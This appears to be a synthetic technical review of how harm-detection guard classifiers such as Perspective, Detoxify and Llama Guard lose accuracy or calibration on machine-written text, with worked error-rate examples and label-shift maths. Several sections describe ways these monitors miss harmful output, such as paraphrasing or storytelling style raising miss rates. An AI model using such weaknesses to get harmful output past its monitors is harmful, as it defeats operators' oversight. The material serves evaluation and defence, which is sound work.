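# Detecting without fresh labels that a guard classifier's error rates have changed on machine-written text

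## Guard classifiers, their error rates and what calibration means

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. News sites use guards to screen reader comments, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen both what users type and what the chatbot writes back. Many guards learned from comments that people wrote and other people rated. Such a guard may miss more harmful text, or raise more false alarms, when a language model wrote the text. The operator may not notice, because the guard keeps returning scores. Human labels on the new text would show whether its error rates had changed, but often nobody has them. The problem is then how much an operator can learn from the scores alone.

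A guard gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags every text that scores at or above a threshold the operator picks. The operator also decides what happens to flagged texts. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) studied Perspective API, a comment-scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. They describe how a site can warn a commenter before the comment goes up, sort the moderators' queue by score, or publish low-scoring comments without human review. Jigsaw advises against fully automatic moderation.

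Thresholds vary too. Talk, a commenting system for news sites, set its default threshold at 0.8 on Perspective's score, according to Coral, the project behind it. Researchers have often used 0.5, and Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, criticize the use of ad hoc values such as 0.7, which papers often don't report. Lowering the threshold makes a guard catch more harmful text but also flag more harmless text, so an error rate applies only to a guard at a particular threshold.

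### From comment sections to model output

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. Its main score is for toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language of the kind that drives people out of a discussion. For the training data, as Rieder and Skop recount, crowd workers rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their answers into one label. The model that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, introduced later had 38 million training records, which Jigsaw drew from live traffic to the service and gave to human annotators. (By then researchers were also sending model output through the service, so some machine text may have slipped in.)

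*Detoxify*, by Hanu and Thewlis, is the best-known open alternative. They trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw held between 2018 and 2020. The comments came from Wikipedia discussion pages and from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites, and each was rated by up to ten annotators. Hanu and Thewlis list research, further fine-tuning and helping content moderators as intended uses, but not screening a chatbot.

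Both tools were still used to score model output. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that the team had been thinking about people talking to each other, and that developers of generative models then found a second use for Perspective. She named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used it to evaluate their models. Much of this scoring used *RealToxicityPrompts*, a benchmark that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built from 100,000 sentence openings. A language model continues each opening, Perspective scores the continuation, and a score above 0.5 counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues checked by hand how well the scores carried over to machine-written text, but only on 100 human texts and 100 from GPT-2. Their judgments matched the scores on 88% of the human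 texts and 80% of the GPT-2 texts.

Many current guards have a different origin. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a language model fine-tuned to judge conversations between people and AI systems, and WildGuard, ShieldGemma and others followed. These guards learned from prompts and responses, so machine text is nothing new to them. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain how such a guard arrives at a score. It receives an instruction together with the user's prompt, or the prompt and the response, and generates a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it picks the word, the model has a raw number (a logit, written $z$) for each candidate, and the score is the "unsafe" share of the two:

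$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The shift from human to machine text is therefore largest for the older comment classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify. Newer guards face a smaller shift whenever the model they monitor changes, because their training data came from particular models with particular writing patterns. When Liu and colleagues split one benchmark by the model that wrote the responses, Llama Guard's calibration error (defined below) was 10.5% on text from Llama 2 and 49.4% on text from Solar.

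### Error rates and the share of harmful text

At a given threshold, a guard's false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Neither rate depends directly on prevalence, the share of all texts that are harmful, because each is calculated from only one class of text.

Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and the guard has an FNR of 4% and an FPR of 1.8%.

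| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 178 | 274 |
| Passed | 4 | 9,722 | 9,726 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The guard catches 96 of the 100 harmful outputs, but it also flags 1.8% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 178. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, is therefore 96 out of 274, or about 35%.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence, and labelled datasets tend to contain far more harm than live traffic. Much of this work uses Wikipedia data from *Ex Machina*, for which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd workers label 37,611 randomly sampled comments. Only 0.9% contained personal attacks, too few to train on, so they added 78,126 comments by users blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. This raised the share of attacks in the combined set to 11.7%. With the same FNR and FPR, the guard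 in the example would have a precision of about 88% on the combined set and about 33% on the random sample. A drop in precision after deployment therefore doesn't prove that the guard has got worse.

The reverse case is more worrying. If the FNR in the example rises from 4% to 20%, the guard misses 20 harmful outputs instead of 4, and the number of flags falls from 274 to 258. Chance alone produces differences of about 16 between batches of 10,000, so an operator watching the flag count would have no reason to suspect a problem.

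### Calibration

If the scores were trustworthy probabilities, an operator could learn more from them than from a count of flags. The calibration curve gives, for each score, the share of texts with that score that are harmful. A guard is calibrated when this share equals the score, so that 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are harmful. Calibration drift is a change in this curve between the human-written text used to calibrate the guard and the machine-written text it now screens.

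The meaning of a classifier's score depends on the labels it was trained on. Wulczyn and colleagues trained some of their models on the raters' majority verdict and others on the full spread of ratings. A score of 0.7 from the first kind of model means a 70% chance that most raters would call the comment an attack, while the same score from the second kind means that an expected 70% of raters would. A comment that seven in ten raters call an attack is therefore a clear positive under the majority label but a contested case under the full spread of ratings. Checking calibration against the wrong kind of label will make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

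Calibration also holds only for a particular set of texts. Gehman and colleagues read Perspective's scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had fitted them to labelled data with isotonic regression, which adjusts scores to observed frequencies while keeping their order. Hartmann and colleagues object that the scores were normalised to an artificial class balance. If half the texts in the calibration set are toxic, a score of 0.9 means nine toxic texts for every harmless one at that score. In traffic where only 1% of texts are toxic, harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 99 to 1. If the model and the character of the toxic and harmless texts are unchanged, the ratio at that score becomes 9 toxic texts to 99 harmless ones, so about 8% of those texts are toxic instead of 90%.

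The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It works with the guard's confidence in its own verdict, which is the score itself for a text it calls harmful and one minus the score for a text it calls harmless (the cut here is normally 0.5, whatever threshold the operator uses). One sorts the $N$ texts into $M$ bins by confidence and compares, in each bin $B_m$, the average confidence with the share of correct verdicts:

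$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

If 9,000 of 10,000 texts fall in a bin with average confidence 0.97 and accuracy 0.95, and the other 1,000 fall in a bin with average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.60, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 3.3%. Liu and colleagues computed the ECE of nine guards on a range of public benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Several guards gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence and were wrong much more often than that implies. Liu and colleagues left out commercial services such as Perspective, arguing that their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

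A guard with a low ECE can still be useless. In the earlier example, one text in a hundred is harmful, so a guard that gives every text a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, yet it misses every harmful text at any threshold above 0.01. When harm is rare, easy harmless texts dominate the average, so a guard can go badly wrong on the few texts that matter while the ECE barely changes.

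### What the deployer has, and why labels are missing

A deployer typically has the guard, a set of old, labelled human comments (the source data) and a growing stream of unlabelled machine text (the target data). From the source data they know the guard's FNR, FPR and calibration curve on human text. On the target data they see only the guard's scores. Those scores can change because harm has become more or less common (label shift), because the mix of texts has changed (covariate shift), because texts that counted as harmless now count as harmful or vice versa (concept shift), or because the guard has started making new mistakes.

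The cost of measuring error rates by labelling new text depends partly on how rare harmful text is. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives a rate of about 600 comments an hour for a paid annotator looking for personal attacks on Reddit. At that rate, one person can label 10,000 texts in about 17 hours, which many companies could afford. At a prevalence of 1%, though, only about 100 of those texts would be harmful. If the guard misses 4 of them, the true FNR could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Labelling only the flagged texts is much cheaper and gives the precision, but it doesn't reveal the four misses, which are among the 9,726 texts the guard passed.

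One rater is also not really enough. In the same Reddit work, two annotators agreed on 96 of 100 comments. That is substantial agreement by the usual standards, but the 4% disagreement rate is more than twice the 1.8% FPR that such labels would be used to measure. Wulczyn and colleagues used at least ten raters per comment, which would turn 17 hours into roughly 170, and chatbot responses are often longer than comments. The labelling would also have to be repeated for each new generating model. Steady exposure to highly toxic text can do raters lasting psychological harm. Even an operator who can afford the labelling may have no right to show chatbot conversations to anyone, because they may be private.

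### When the guard changes instead of the text

The cases so far involve a fixed guard and changing text, but a guard run as a hosted service can also change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical.

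Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark of language models. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic output, only because its original scores came from an older version of the classifier. The toxicity figure for another published result, only months old, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, and they found no announcement that would explain it. Jigsaw had warned users that it could not notify them of every update. Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, list this silent retraining among the main drawbacks of relying on the service. They see the same risk in OpenAI's moderation endpoint, where the name "omni-moderation-latest" can point to a different model from one month to the next.

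When a guard's scores drift on machine text, the cause may therefore be a change in the text or in the guard. An operator can tell these apart without labels. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend regularly rescoring a fixed control set; if the scores of those unchanged texts move, the guard has changed. A guard with downloadable weights makes this easier, because the operator can freeze the version. For Llama Guard and similar models, the operator also has to freeze the written policy in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point out that people version these policies no more carefully than they did the models.

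Perspective's users will soon have to replace their guard entirely. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. Thresholds and calibration curves fitted to Perspective's scores will not carry over to a replacement, even to Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's data. Operators who kept their labelled comments can at least run them through the new guard to measure its FNR and FPR on human text, which takes only computation. For comparison with the old scores, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's output on 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets. Anyone who wants Perspective's scores on their own machine-written text has to collect them before the shutdown.

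## How error rates change on machine text

Several research groups have collected the labels that a deployer usually lacks, and their results differ on whether error rates rise or fall on machine-written text. One detector missed nearly eight times as many harmful posts after a language model had paraphrased them, but eight hate-speech detectors did better on language model output than on social media comments.

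Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Papers in this field often report accuracy or an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), both of which combine misses and false alarms into one number. Recall is the share of harmful texts that a guard flags, so it equals one minus the FNR. Readers can often calculate both the FNR and the FPR from the published figures, because precision, recall and the number of texts in each class together determine them.

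### A self-harm detector before and after deployment

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, followed one detector from training to use at IBM. They trained it on Reddit posts whose labels came from the forum, not individual review. Posts from the forum SuicideWatch counted as self-harm, and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless. They drew 40,000 posts and held back a tenth for testing. On those human-written posts, the detector had an FNR of 3.97% and an FPR of 1.77%.

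They then paraphrased the test posts with a version of T5, a Google language model that predates today's chatbots, and ran the same detector again. The FNR rose to 30.15%, while the FPR barely changed, at 1.87%. The detector missed about 590 of some 1,970 harmful posts, up from about 80, and false alarms went from about 36 to 38. Accuracy fell from 97.15% to 84.23%, almost entirely because of the additional misses.

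How much of this is due to machine wording depends on whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, because each one was given its original's label. Zhang and Ren checked this by computing a similarity score for each original and its paraphrase. More than 98% of pairs scored above 0.8, but their own examples show that the check is loose. One paraphrase left out the sentences where the writer describes being lonely. Another, of a harmless post about online privacy, added the words "or just disappearing", and the detector flagged it. Some of the 590 misses may therefore be posts that no longer expressed what had made them harmful, which can happen in any paraphrased test set.

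*Know Thy Judge* (2025) offers some evidence that style alone can change a guard's error rates. In its experiment, a language model rewrote other models' responses as bullet points, news or storytelling, which had almost no effect on human judgments. But storytelling raised the FNR by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. It raised Llama Guard's FPR instead, by 6 points. Bullet points made every guard slightly more accurate. These guards were trained on model output, so even plenty of machine text in training doesn't ensure that a guard's error rates will hold when the style changes.

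The largest error rates in Zhang and Ren's work come from deployment data. They took 20,000 texts from internal logs of people using language models, and 6,000 records, each with a context, a question and a model's answer, from a platform where users submit material for training a model. Five people annotated every text, and only those on which all five agreed were kept. The numbers of harmful texts below are calculated from the published rates.

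| Test set | Texts | Harmful | FNR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 4,000 | about 1,970 | 3.97% | 1.77% | 97.15% |
| Paraphrased posts | 4,000 | about 1,970 | 30.15% | 1.87% | 84.23% |
| Logs | 20,000 | 89 | 64.04% | 0.37% | 99.35% |
| Answers | 6,000 | 16 | 37.50% | 1.15% | 98.75% |
| Questions | 6,000 | 8 | 87.50% | 0.62% | 99.30% |
| Contexts | 6,000 | 8 or 9 | 100% | 0.87% | 98.99% |

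Accuracy is nearly useless as a warning sign in the logs. The detector missed 57 of the 89 harmful texts there, yet its accuracy was higher than on the Reddit posts. A detector that never flagged anything would have been even more accurate, at 99.56%, because only one text in 225 was harmful.

The smaller sets provide only weak evidence. Missing 7 of 8 harmful questions is consistent with a true FNR from about 47% to nearly 100%. For the answers, the rates that Zhang and Ren give for a later version of the detector fit 6 harmful texts rather than 16, so the 37.5% deserves little weight. The result for the logs is firmer, with a plausible range of roughly 54% to 73%. But the logs mix users' prompts with models' responses, so it measures deployment as a whole rather than the effect of machine authorship. Dropping every text on which the annotators disagreed also removed the hard cases, on which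 the detector would probably have done worse.

The FPR fell from 1.77% on Reddit to 0.37% on the production logs, even though Zhang and Ren describe the trouble in production as a high level of false refusals. Precision fell from 98.13% to 30.19%, and the rarity of harm in the logs is enough to explain that drop. If both error rates had stayed at their Reddit values, precision on the logs would have been only about 20%. The false refusals that users would notice were therefore a result of low prevalence. The classifier did get worse at catching harmful text, but nobody sees those misses.

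Zhang and Ren retrained the detector with its false alarms on the logs as a third, "neutral" class. They added no new examples of self-harm, but the FNR on the logs still fell to 6.74%, or 6 misses out of 89. This suggests that the harmful log texts resembled the Reddit posts, and that the old detector's boundary was in the wrong place because its only harmless training examples were teenagers' posts. However, the new training texts came from the same logs as the benchmark, so part of the gain may be specific to that source.

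### Eight hate-speech detectors and six generators

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, found the opposite direction overall. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four open models six short prompts about each of 34 identity groups. Three prompts asked for something toxic, harmful or negative about the group, and the other three asked for something positive or neutral. They sent each prompt alone and also inside two jailbreak prompts, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. Two annotators labelled every output, and a third settled disagreements. After discarding 3,178 refusals, they had 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful.

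The table shows five of the eight detectors tested on this set: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, the two versions of Detoxify, and TweetHate, which was trained on tweets. The FNR and FPR are calculated from the published precision and recall on all 7,838 texts. Each F1 score is the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless texts. The human texts are comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

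| Detector | FNR | FPR | F1, human text | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 13% | 22% | 0.679 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| OpenAI moderation | 10% | 19% | 0.632 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 14% | 28% | 0.595 | 0.782 | 0.598 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 24% | 29% | 0.543 | 0.700 | 0.584 |
| TweetHate | 19% | 8% | 0.742 | 0.840 | 0.824 |

In 46 of the 48 pairings of eight detectors with six generators, the detector had a higher F1 on machine text than on human comments. The two exceptions were Perspective on GPT-4 and TweetHate on OPT, an older open model from Meta. Shen and colleagues plotted the texts by their features and found that the human comments were more scattered than the machine texts, with some overlap. They think this may explain why detectors that were never trained on machine text still work on it.

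A simpler reason is that the two collections differ in more than who wrote them. A model told to say something toxic about a named group will often be blunt, whereas people on social media also use irony, allusion and half-finished arguments. The share of hateful texts also differs between the collections, which affects F1 even when the error rates are the same. HateBench is good evidence that these detectors recognise most hate speech that a model writes on request, but weaker evidence that machine authorship itself makes hate speech easier to detect.

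The comparison between generators is more useful, because the prompts are the same. Perspective was right on 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, so its FPR rose from 18.5% to 53.7%. Shen and colleagues don't give the FNRs, but their F1 scores and class counts imply about 6% for GPT-3.5 and about 2% for GPT-4, so Perspective caught a slightly larger share of GPT-4's hate speech. The fall in F1 from 0.878 to 0.621 doesn't show which error rate rose, and could be misread as Perspective missing more of GPT-4's hate speech.

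Shen and colleagues give two main reasons for the drop. GPT-4's texts were harder to read, less natural, more varied in vocabulary and more profane than GPT-3.5's, and they lay further from human comments in the plot of features. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, against 17% of GPT-3.5's, often just to intensify the tone. They conclude that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models, but their evidence comes from only one newer model, and the prompts may have caused the swearing. Researchers who later repeated the study noticed that jailbreak prompts led models to use profane language even when the content wasn't hateful, so an operator whose chatbot never swears has less reason to expect an FPR of 54%.

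Error rates also vary by topic, and the pattern on human text doesn't carry over to machine text. On human comments, Perspective's F1 was higher for texts about bisexual (0.847), gay (0.804) and lesbian (0.836) people than for texts about straight people (0.757). On machine text, it was lower for the same three groups (0.751, 0.667 and 0.675) than for straight people (0.834). A deployer who had used human comments to find the guard's weak spots would have checked the wrong topics on machine text.

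### What the 2026 reproduction confirmed and changed

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reran most of the detectors on the original labelled texts and then generated a new set. The rerun confirmed the main results. Perspective's accuracy was 82.0% (82.1% in the original) and TweetHate's was 85.9% (86.6%). Detectors again did worse on human comments than on most of the machine text, and worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's.

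Some apparent changes come from how F1 was calculated. Becker and colleagues used the F1 for the hateful class alone, while the original averaged both classes. With the original verdicts, that change of formula alone would raise Perspective's score on GPT-3.5 from 0.878 to 0.933, the figure they report. The fall in the FNR of Detoxify's Unbiased version, from 24% to about 8%, does look real. A lower threshold would normally catch more hate but also raise more false alarms, and the FPR was about 30% both times. The threshold is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and Becker and colleagues credit an updated model.

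They also set each detector's threshold at the value that gave the best F1 on the labelled texts, which a deployer without labels can't do. With these thresholds, nearly every detector raised many false alarms on texts about gay people. The original results didn't show this pattern, and Becker and colleagues attributed it to the thresholds.

For the new set they used nine generators and obtained 10,953 texts after removing refusals. GPT-4 had written 321 hateful texts for the first study but wrote none for this one. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, two newer OpenAI models, also wrote none, whereas Mistral-Instruct wrote 1,253. Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors still perform worse on text from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their new data can't show whether this is true of the FNR, because a detector can't miss hateful text that a generator never produced. Only the FPR can be measured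 for such a generator.

The labels in the new set are also weaker. Becker and colleagues didn't have time to annotate 16,524 raw outputs by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model. Its labels matched 86.4% of the human labels in the original set. It mislabelled harmless texts as hateful more often (748 times) than hateful texts as harmless (270 times). Its accuracy on the binary choice between hateful and harmless was 86.6%, the same figure that the original study reports for TweetHate, the best of the detectors that its labels were meant to evaluate.

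Its errors also varied by generator, from 6.2% of GPT-3.5's texts to 28.9% of OPT's. Human annotators had also agreed least on OPT's texts, so some of them may have no clear answer. OpenAI's current moderation model scored highest on the new set, with an F1 of 0.891 against 0.835 for the runner-up. Becker and colleagues suspect that it led because the labeller and detector come from the same company. If a deployer uses a strong model to label texts, a guard that shares the labeller's mistakes will look better than it is.

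### The selection effect

A selection effect can raise a guard's FNR even though the guard has not changed. Developers have used guards to clean training data, steer models and block outputs. With these controls, a generator produces less hate speech and other harmful text, but most of the harmful text that remains is of the kind the guard failed to recognise.

In the earlier example, a chatbot produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and a guard catches 96 of those and wrongly flags 178 harmless ones. If the developer blocks everything the guard flags and sends the rest to a website that runs the same guard at the same threshold, four harmful texts reach the website. The guard passes all four, so its FNR there is 100%.

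Training the generator has the same effect, but milder. Suppose the developer trains it until it writes only 5 of the 96 recognisable harmful texts but still writes the 4 unrecognisable ones. It now produces 9 harmful texts instead of 100, but the guard misses 4 of the 9, so the guard's FNR rises from 4% to 44%. If the 178 false alarms also remain, precision drops from 35% to about 3%.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, observed this change in false alarms before chatbots were common. They reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model in three ways: removing training documents that Perspective scored above a cut-off, rejecting outputs that a second classifier scored as toxic, and steering the model away from toxic text during generation. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting, in samples that deliberately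 over-represented high-scoring texts.

The raters judged that these measures did make the model less toxic. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the share that people also found toxic shrank as the filtering got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the high-scoring texts were false positives. When Welbl and colleagues combined all three methods, only three continuations in the sample scored 0.75 or more, so the evidence for that case is limited.

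Some of that fall in precision would happen whenever harm becomes rarer, but the texts themselves had also changed. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% of the standard model's contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% for the model with the most heavily filtered training data. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear. The filter had removed the obvious insults, and texts that merely mentioned a group made up a larger share of what Perspective still flagged. A method that assumes only prevalence has changed will therefore give wrong results on a filtered generator's flagged texts, because the mix of those texts has changed as well.

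Welbl and colleagues didn't measure how the FNR changed, so the rise in misses is an inference from the arithmetic. Its size in practice depends on how closely the deployer's guard resembles the developer's filter. Two guards trained on the same comments will probably miss many of the same texts, so the FNR would rise less for a guard trained on different data.

### New kinds of text from human writers

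A guard can fail even on text written by people. In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, and found 7.1% of them toxic. These prompts were questions and instructions to a machine, not comments to other people.

At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective missed 97.3% of the toxic prompts (its FNR), and OpenAI's moderation endpoint missed 88.3%. Most of the texts they flagged were toxic, with precision of 90.9% for Perspective and 84.3% for OpenAI's endpoint. HateBERT, an open model trained on abusive Reddit communities, caught 77.3% of the toxic prompts, but only 6.3% of the texts it flagged were toxic, which is no better than flagging at random.

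Part of the gap could come from how Lin and colleagues defined toxicity. They counted jailbreak prompts as toxic, and many of those contain no rude language. But jailbreak prompts make up only about a quarter of the toxic texts, and leaving them out would raise Perspective's recall only to about 3%. The training data matter more. Lin and colleagues trained the same base model on different datasets and tested each version on their prompts. The version trained on Jigsaw's comments caught 19.0% of the toxic prompts, and the version trained on other prompts from the Vicuna demo caught 68.7%.

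Perspective's scores could still separate many harmless prompts from toxic ones. To save labelling work, Lin and colleagues treated every prompt that scored below about 0.04 as harmless, and in a trial this missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts. But nearly all the toxic prompts also scored below 0.7, so the threshold was far too high for this kind of text. A deployer with labels could have fixed much of this by lowering the threshold, although that would have caused more false alarms.

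This makes it harder to interpret Zhang and Ren's logs, which contain prompts as well as responses. Their FNR of 64% may be due as much to the texts' new subject matter and form as to a model having written some of them. Of their tests, only the paraphrase experiment holds the subject fixed.

### Newer guards and the model that wrote the response

Newer guards are trained on model output, but their calibration still varies with the model that wrote the text. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreak prompts by the model that wrote them and found that expected calibration error (ECE) varied widely across these models for almost all nine guards. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on responses from Qwen to 37.3% on responses from Koala, and that of HarmBench's Mistral-based classifier ranged from 3.0% on Qwen to 30.1% on Solar.

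The same generator's text can be easy for one guard and hard for another. Llama Guard had its lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on responses from Llama 2, while one of Nvidia's Aegis guards had its highest, 40.8%, on them. Liu and colleagues point to the training data, since Llama Guard was trained on responses from Meta's Llama models and the Aegis guards on responses from Mistral. Guards trained on several models' responses classified more consistently across generators, though their ECE still varied considerably.

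These figures are rough because each part held only 33 to 69 responses, which Liu and colleagues sorted into 15 confidence bins. With so few texts per bin, even a perfectly calibrated guard would show an ECE well above zero. Small differences between generators are therefore not meaningful, but Llama Guard's gap between 10.5% on Llama 2 and 49.4% on Solar is far too large to be due to chance.

Llama Guard was best calibrated on Llama 2's responses, but its F1 on them was 44.4%, its lowest across the ten generators. Expected calibration error (ECE) treats errors on harmful and harmless texts alike, so one can't tell from these figures which error rate changed. Most of the guards were also overconfident, so a deployer can't calculate the number of errors directly from their scores.

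Standard calibration methods helped only a little. Temperature scaling divides the guard's raw scores by a constant, chosen on labelled data, to make its confidence less extreme. Liu and colleagues chose the constant on a different benchmark, much as a deployer with old labels would have to, and this lowered Llama Guard's average ECE over the ten generators from 31.7% to 29.0%. Batch calibration needs no labels, since it corrects the guard using its average prediction over a batch of new texts, but it lowered the average ECE only from 31.7% to 31.3%.

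A guard's verdict on a response also depends on the user's prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a blank space, which is harmless after any prompt, and had three versions of Llama Guard classify the blanks. The first version gave "safe" an average probability of 62.1% after harmless prompts and 29.0% after harmful ones. For the third version, the figures were 62.9% and 16.4%. If users start sending more harmful prompts, such a guard will probably flag more responses, even if the chatbot answers as well as before.

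More recent results are similar. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used human labels, found that model-based judges validated on one model's outputs get worse on another's. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used an ensemble of evaluators that passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the ensembles tested. Its designers had tuned it to keep misses low and accepted more false alarms as a result. Trained annotators also find responses to jailbreak prompts hard to judge, so error rates should be lower on ordinary traffic. Still, the figures show that current evaluators can have high rates of both kinds of error, even when they are built for model output.

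### No fixed direction

A deployer can't apply a correction from these studies to another system. Paraphrasing raised the self-harm detector's FNR but didn't change its FPR. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had nearly the opposite effect on Perspective, and most hate-speech detectors did better on requested machine text than on human comments. The generator, the topic and the class of text all affect the result, and a chatbot's developer can change the generator overnight. Without labels, the safer guess is that a guard trained on comments will miss more when it screens a well-filtered chatbot, because both the selection effect and the results on paraphrased text suggest this. That guess could be wrong, and the size of the change would remain unknown.

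## What unlabelled scores can and cannot show

A deployer with no labels for machine-written text still has many classifier scores. The scores can show that something has changed, and with the right assumption, the deployer can use them to work out the new error rates. The scores can sometimes refute an assumption but never confirm it, so the deployer has to justify it on other grounds.

### One distribution, split in two ways

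Every text has a score, $s$, and a label, $y$, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The joint distribution gives the frequency of each combination of score and label. Anyone who knew it for the target data could read off the prevalence, the calibration curve, and the FNR and FPR at any threshold. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain that one can build it from either of two sets of ingredients:

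- the score distribution $p(s)$ and the calibration curve $c(s)$
- the prevalence $\pi$ and the two class-conditional score distributions, $f_1(s)$ for harmful texts and $f_0(s)$ for harmless ones

Both must give the same frequencies, first for harmful texts and then for harmless ones:

$$p(s)\,c(s) = \pi\, f_1(s) \qquad\qquad p(s)\,\bigl(1-c(s)\bigr) = (1-\pi)\, f_0(s)$$

The error rates depend only on the class-conditional distributions. The FNR is the share of $f_1$ below the threshold, and the FPR is the share of $f_0$ at or above it.

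On the source data, the deployer has labels and can estimate every term. On the target data, the scores reveal only $p(s)$. Adding the two equations gives

$$p(s) = \pi\, f_1(s) + (1-\pi)\, f_0(s)$$

with one known quantity on the left and three unknown ones on the right. Collecting more machine text makes the estimate of $p(s)$ more precise but doesn't separate the terms on the right.

Every method without fresh labels therefore has to rely on the source data. Wu and Resnick divide the process into calibration, which uses labels to estimate the joint distribution of scores and labels on a base dataset, and extrapolation, which assumes that part of that distribution still holds on the new dataset. Some methods assume that the calibration curve stays the same, and others assume that the class-conditional distributions do.

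### Three kinds of shift

Label shift means that prevalence changes while the distribution of texts within each class stays the same. The standard example, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), is a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but the symptoms stay the same. For a guard, label shift would mean that a chatbot insults people more or less often than commenters did, but in the same words.

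Covariate shift means the mix of texts changes while any given text is as likely to be harmful as before. For example, a chatbot might write more about medicine and less about politics than the commenters did. Under concept shift, the same text gets a different label in the new setting, perhaps because the company has adopted a stricter policy.

Wu and Resnick link label shift and covariate shift to the direction of causation between text and label. Label shift is plausible when the label comes first, as when a customer likes or dislikes a product and then writes a review. Covariate shift is plausible when the label is a judgment of a finished text, as when other customers decide whether that review is helpful. They place most social media settings in the second group, because the writer's words cause readers to see a message as toxic or not. One could argue, though, that a person who sets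 out to insult somebody has determined the label before choosing the words.

Real data may not fit any of these descriptions. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) puts such cases in a fourth category, "other shift". Tasche notes that researchers have concentrated on label shift and covariate shift because each holds one conditional distribution fixed, which makes the mathematics tractable. Their focus on these two shifts is therefore not evidence that machine-written text follows either.

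### Calibration drift and error rates can change separately

Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, a guard's FNR and FPR stay the same at every threshold. The guard's score depends only on the text, so if the distribution of harmful texts stays the same, the distribution of their scores does too. The same is true of harmless texts.

The calibration curve still moves. Dividing the equation for harmful texts by the one for harmless texts gives the odds of harm at a given score:

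$$\frac{c(s)}{1-c(s)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}$$

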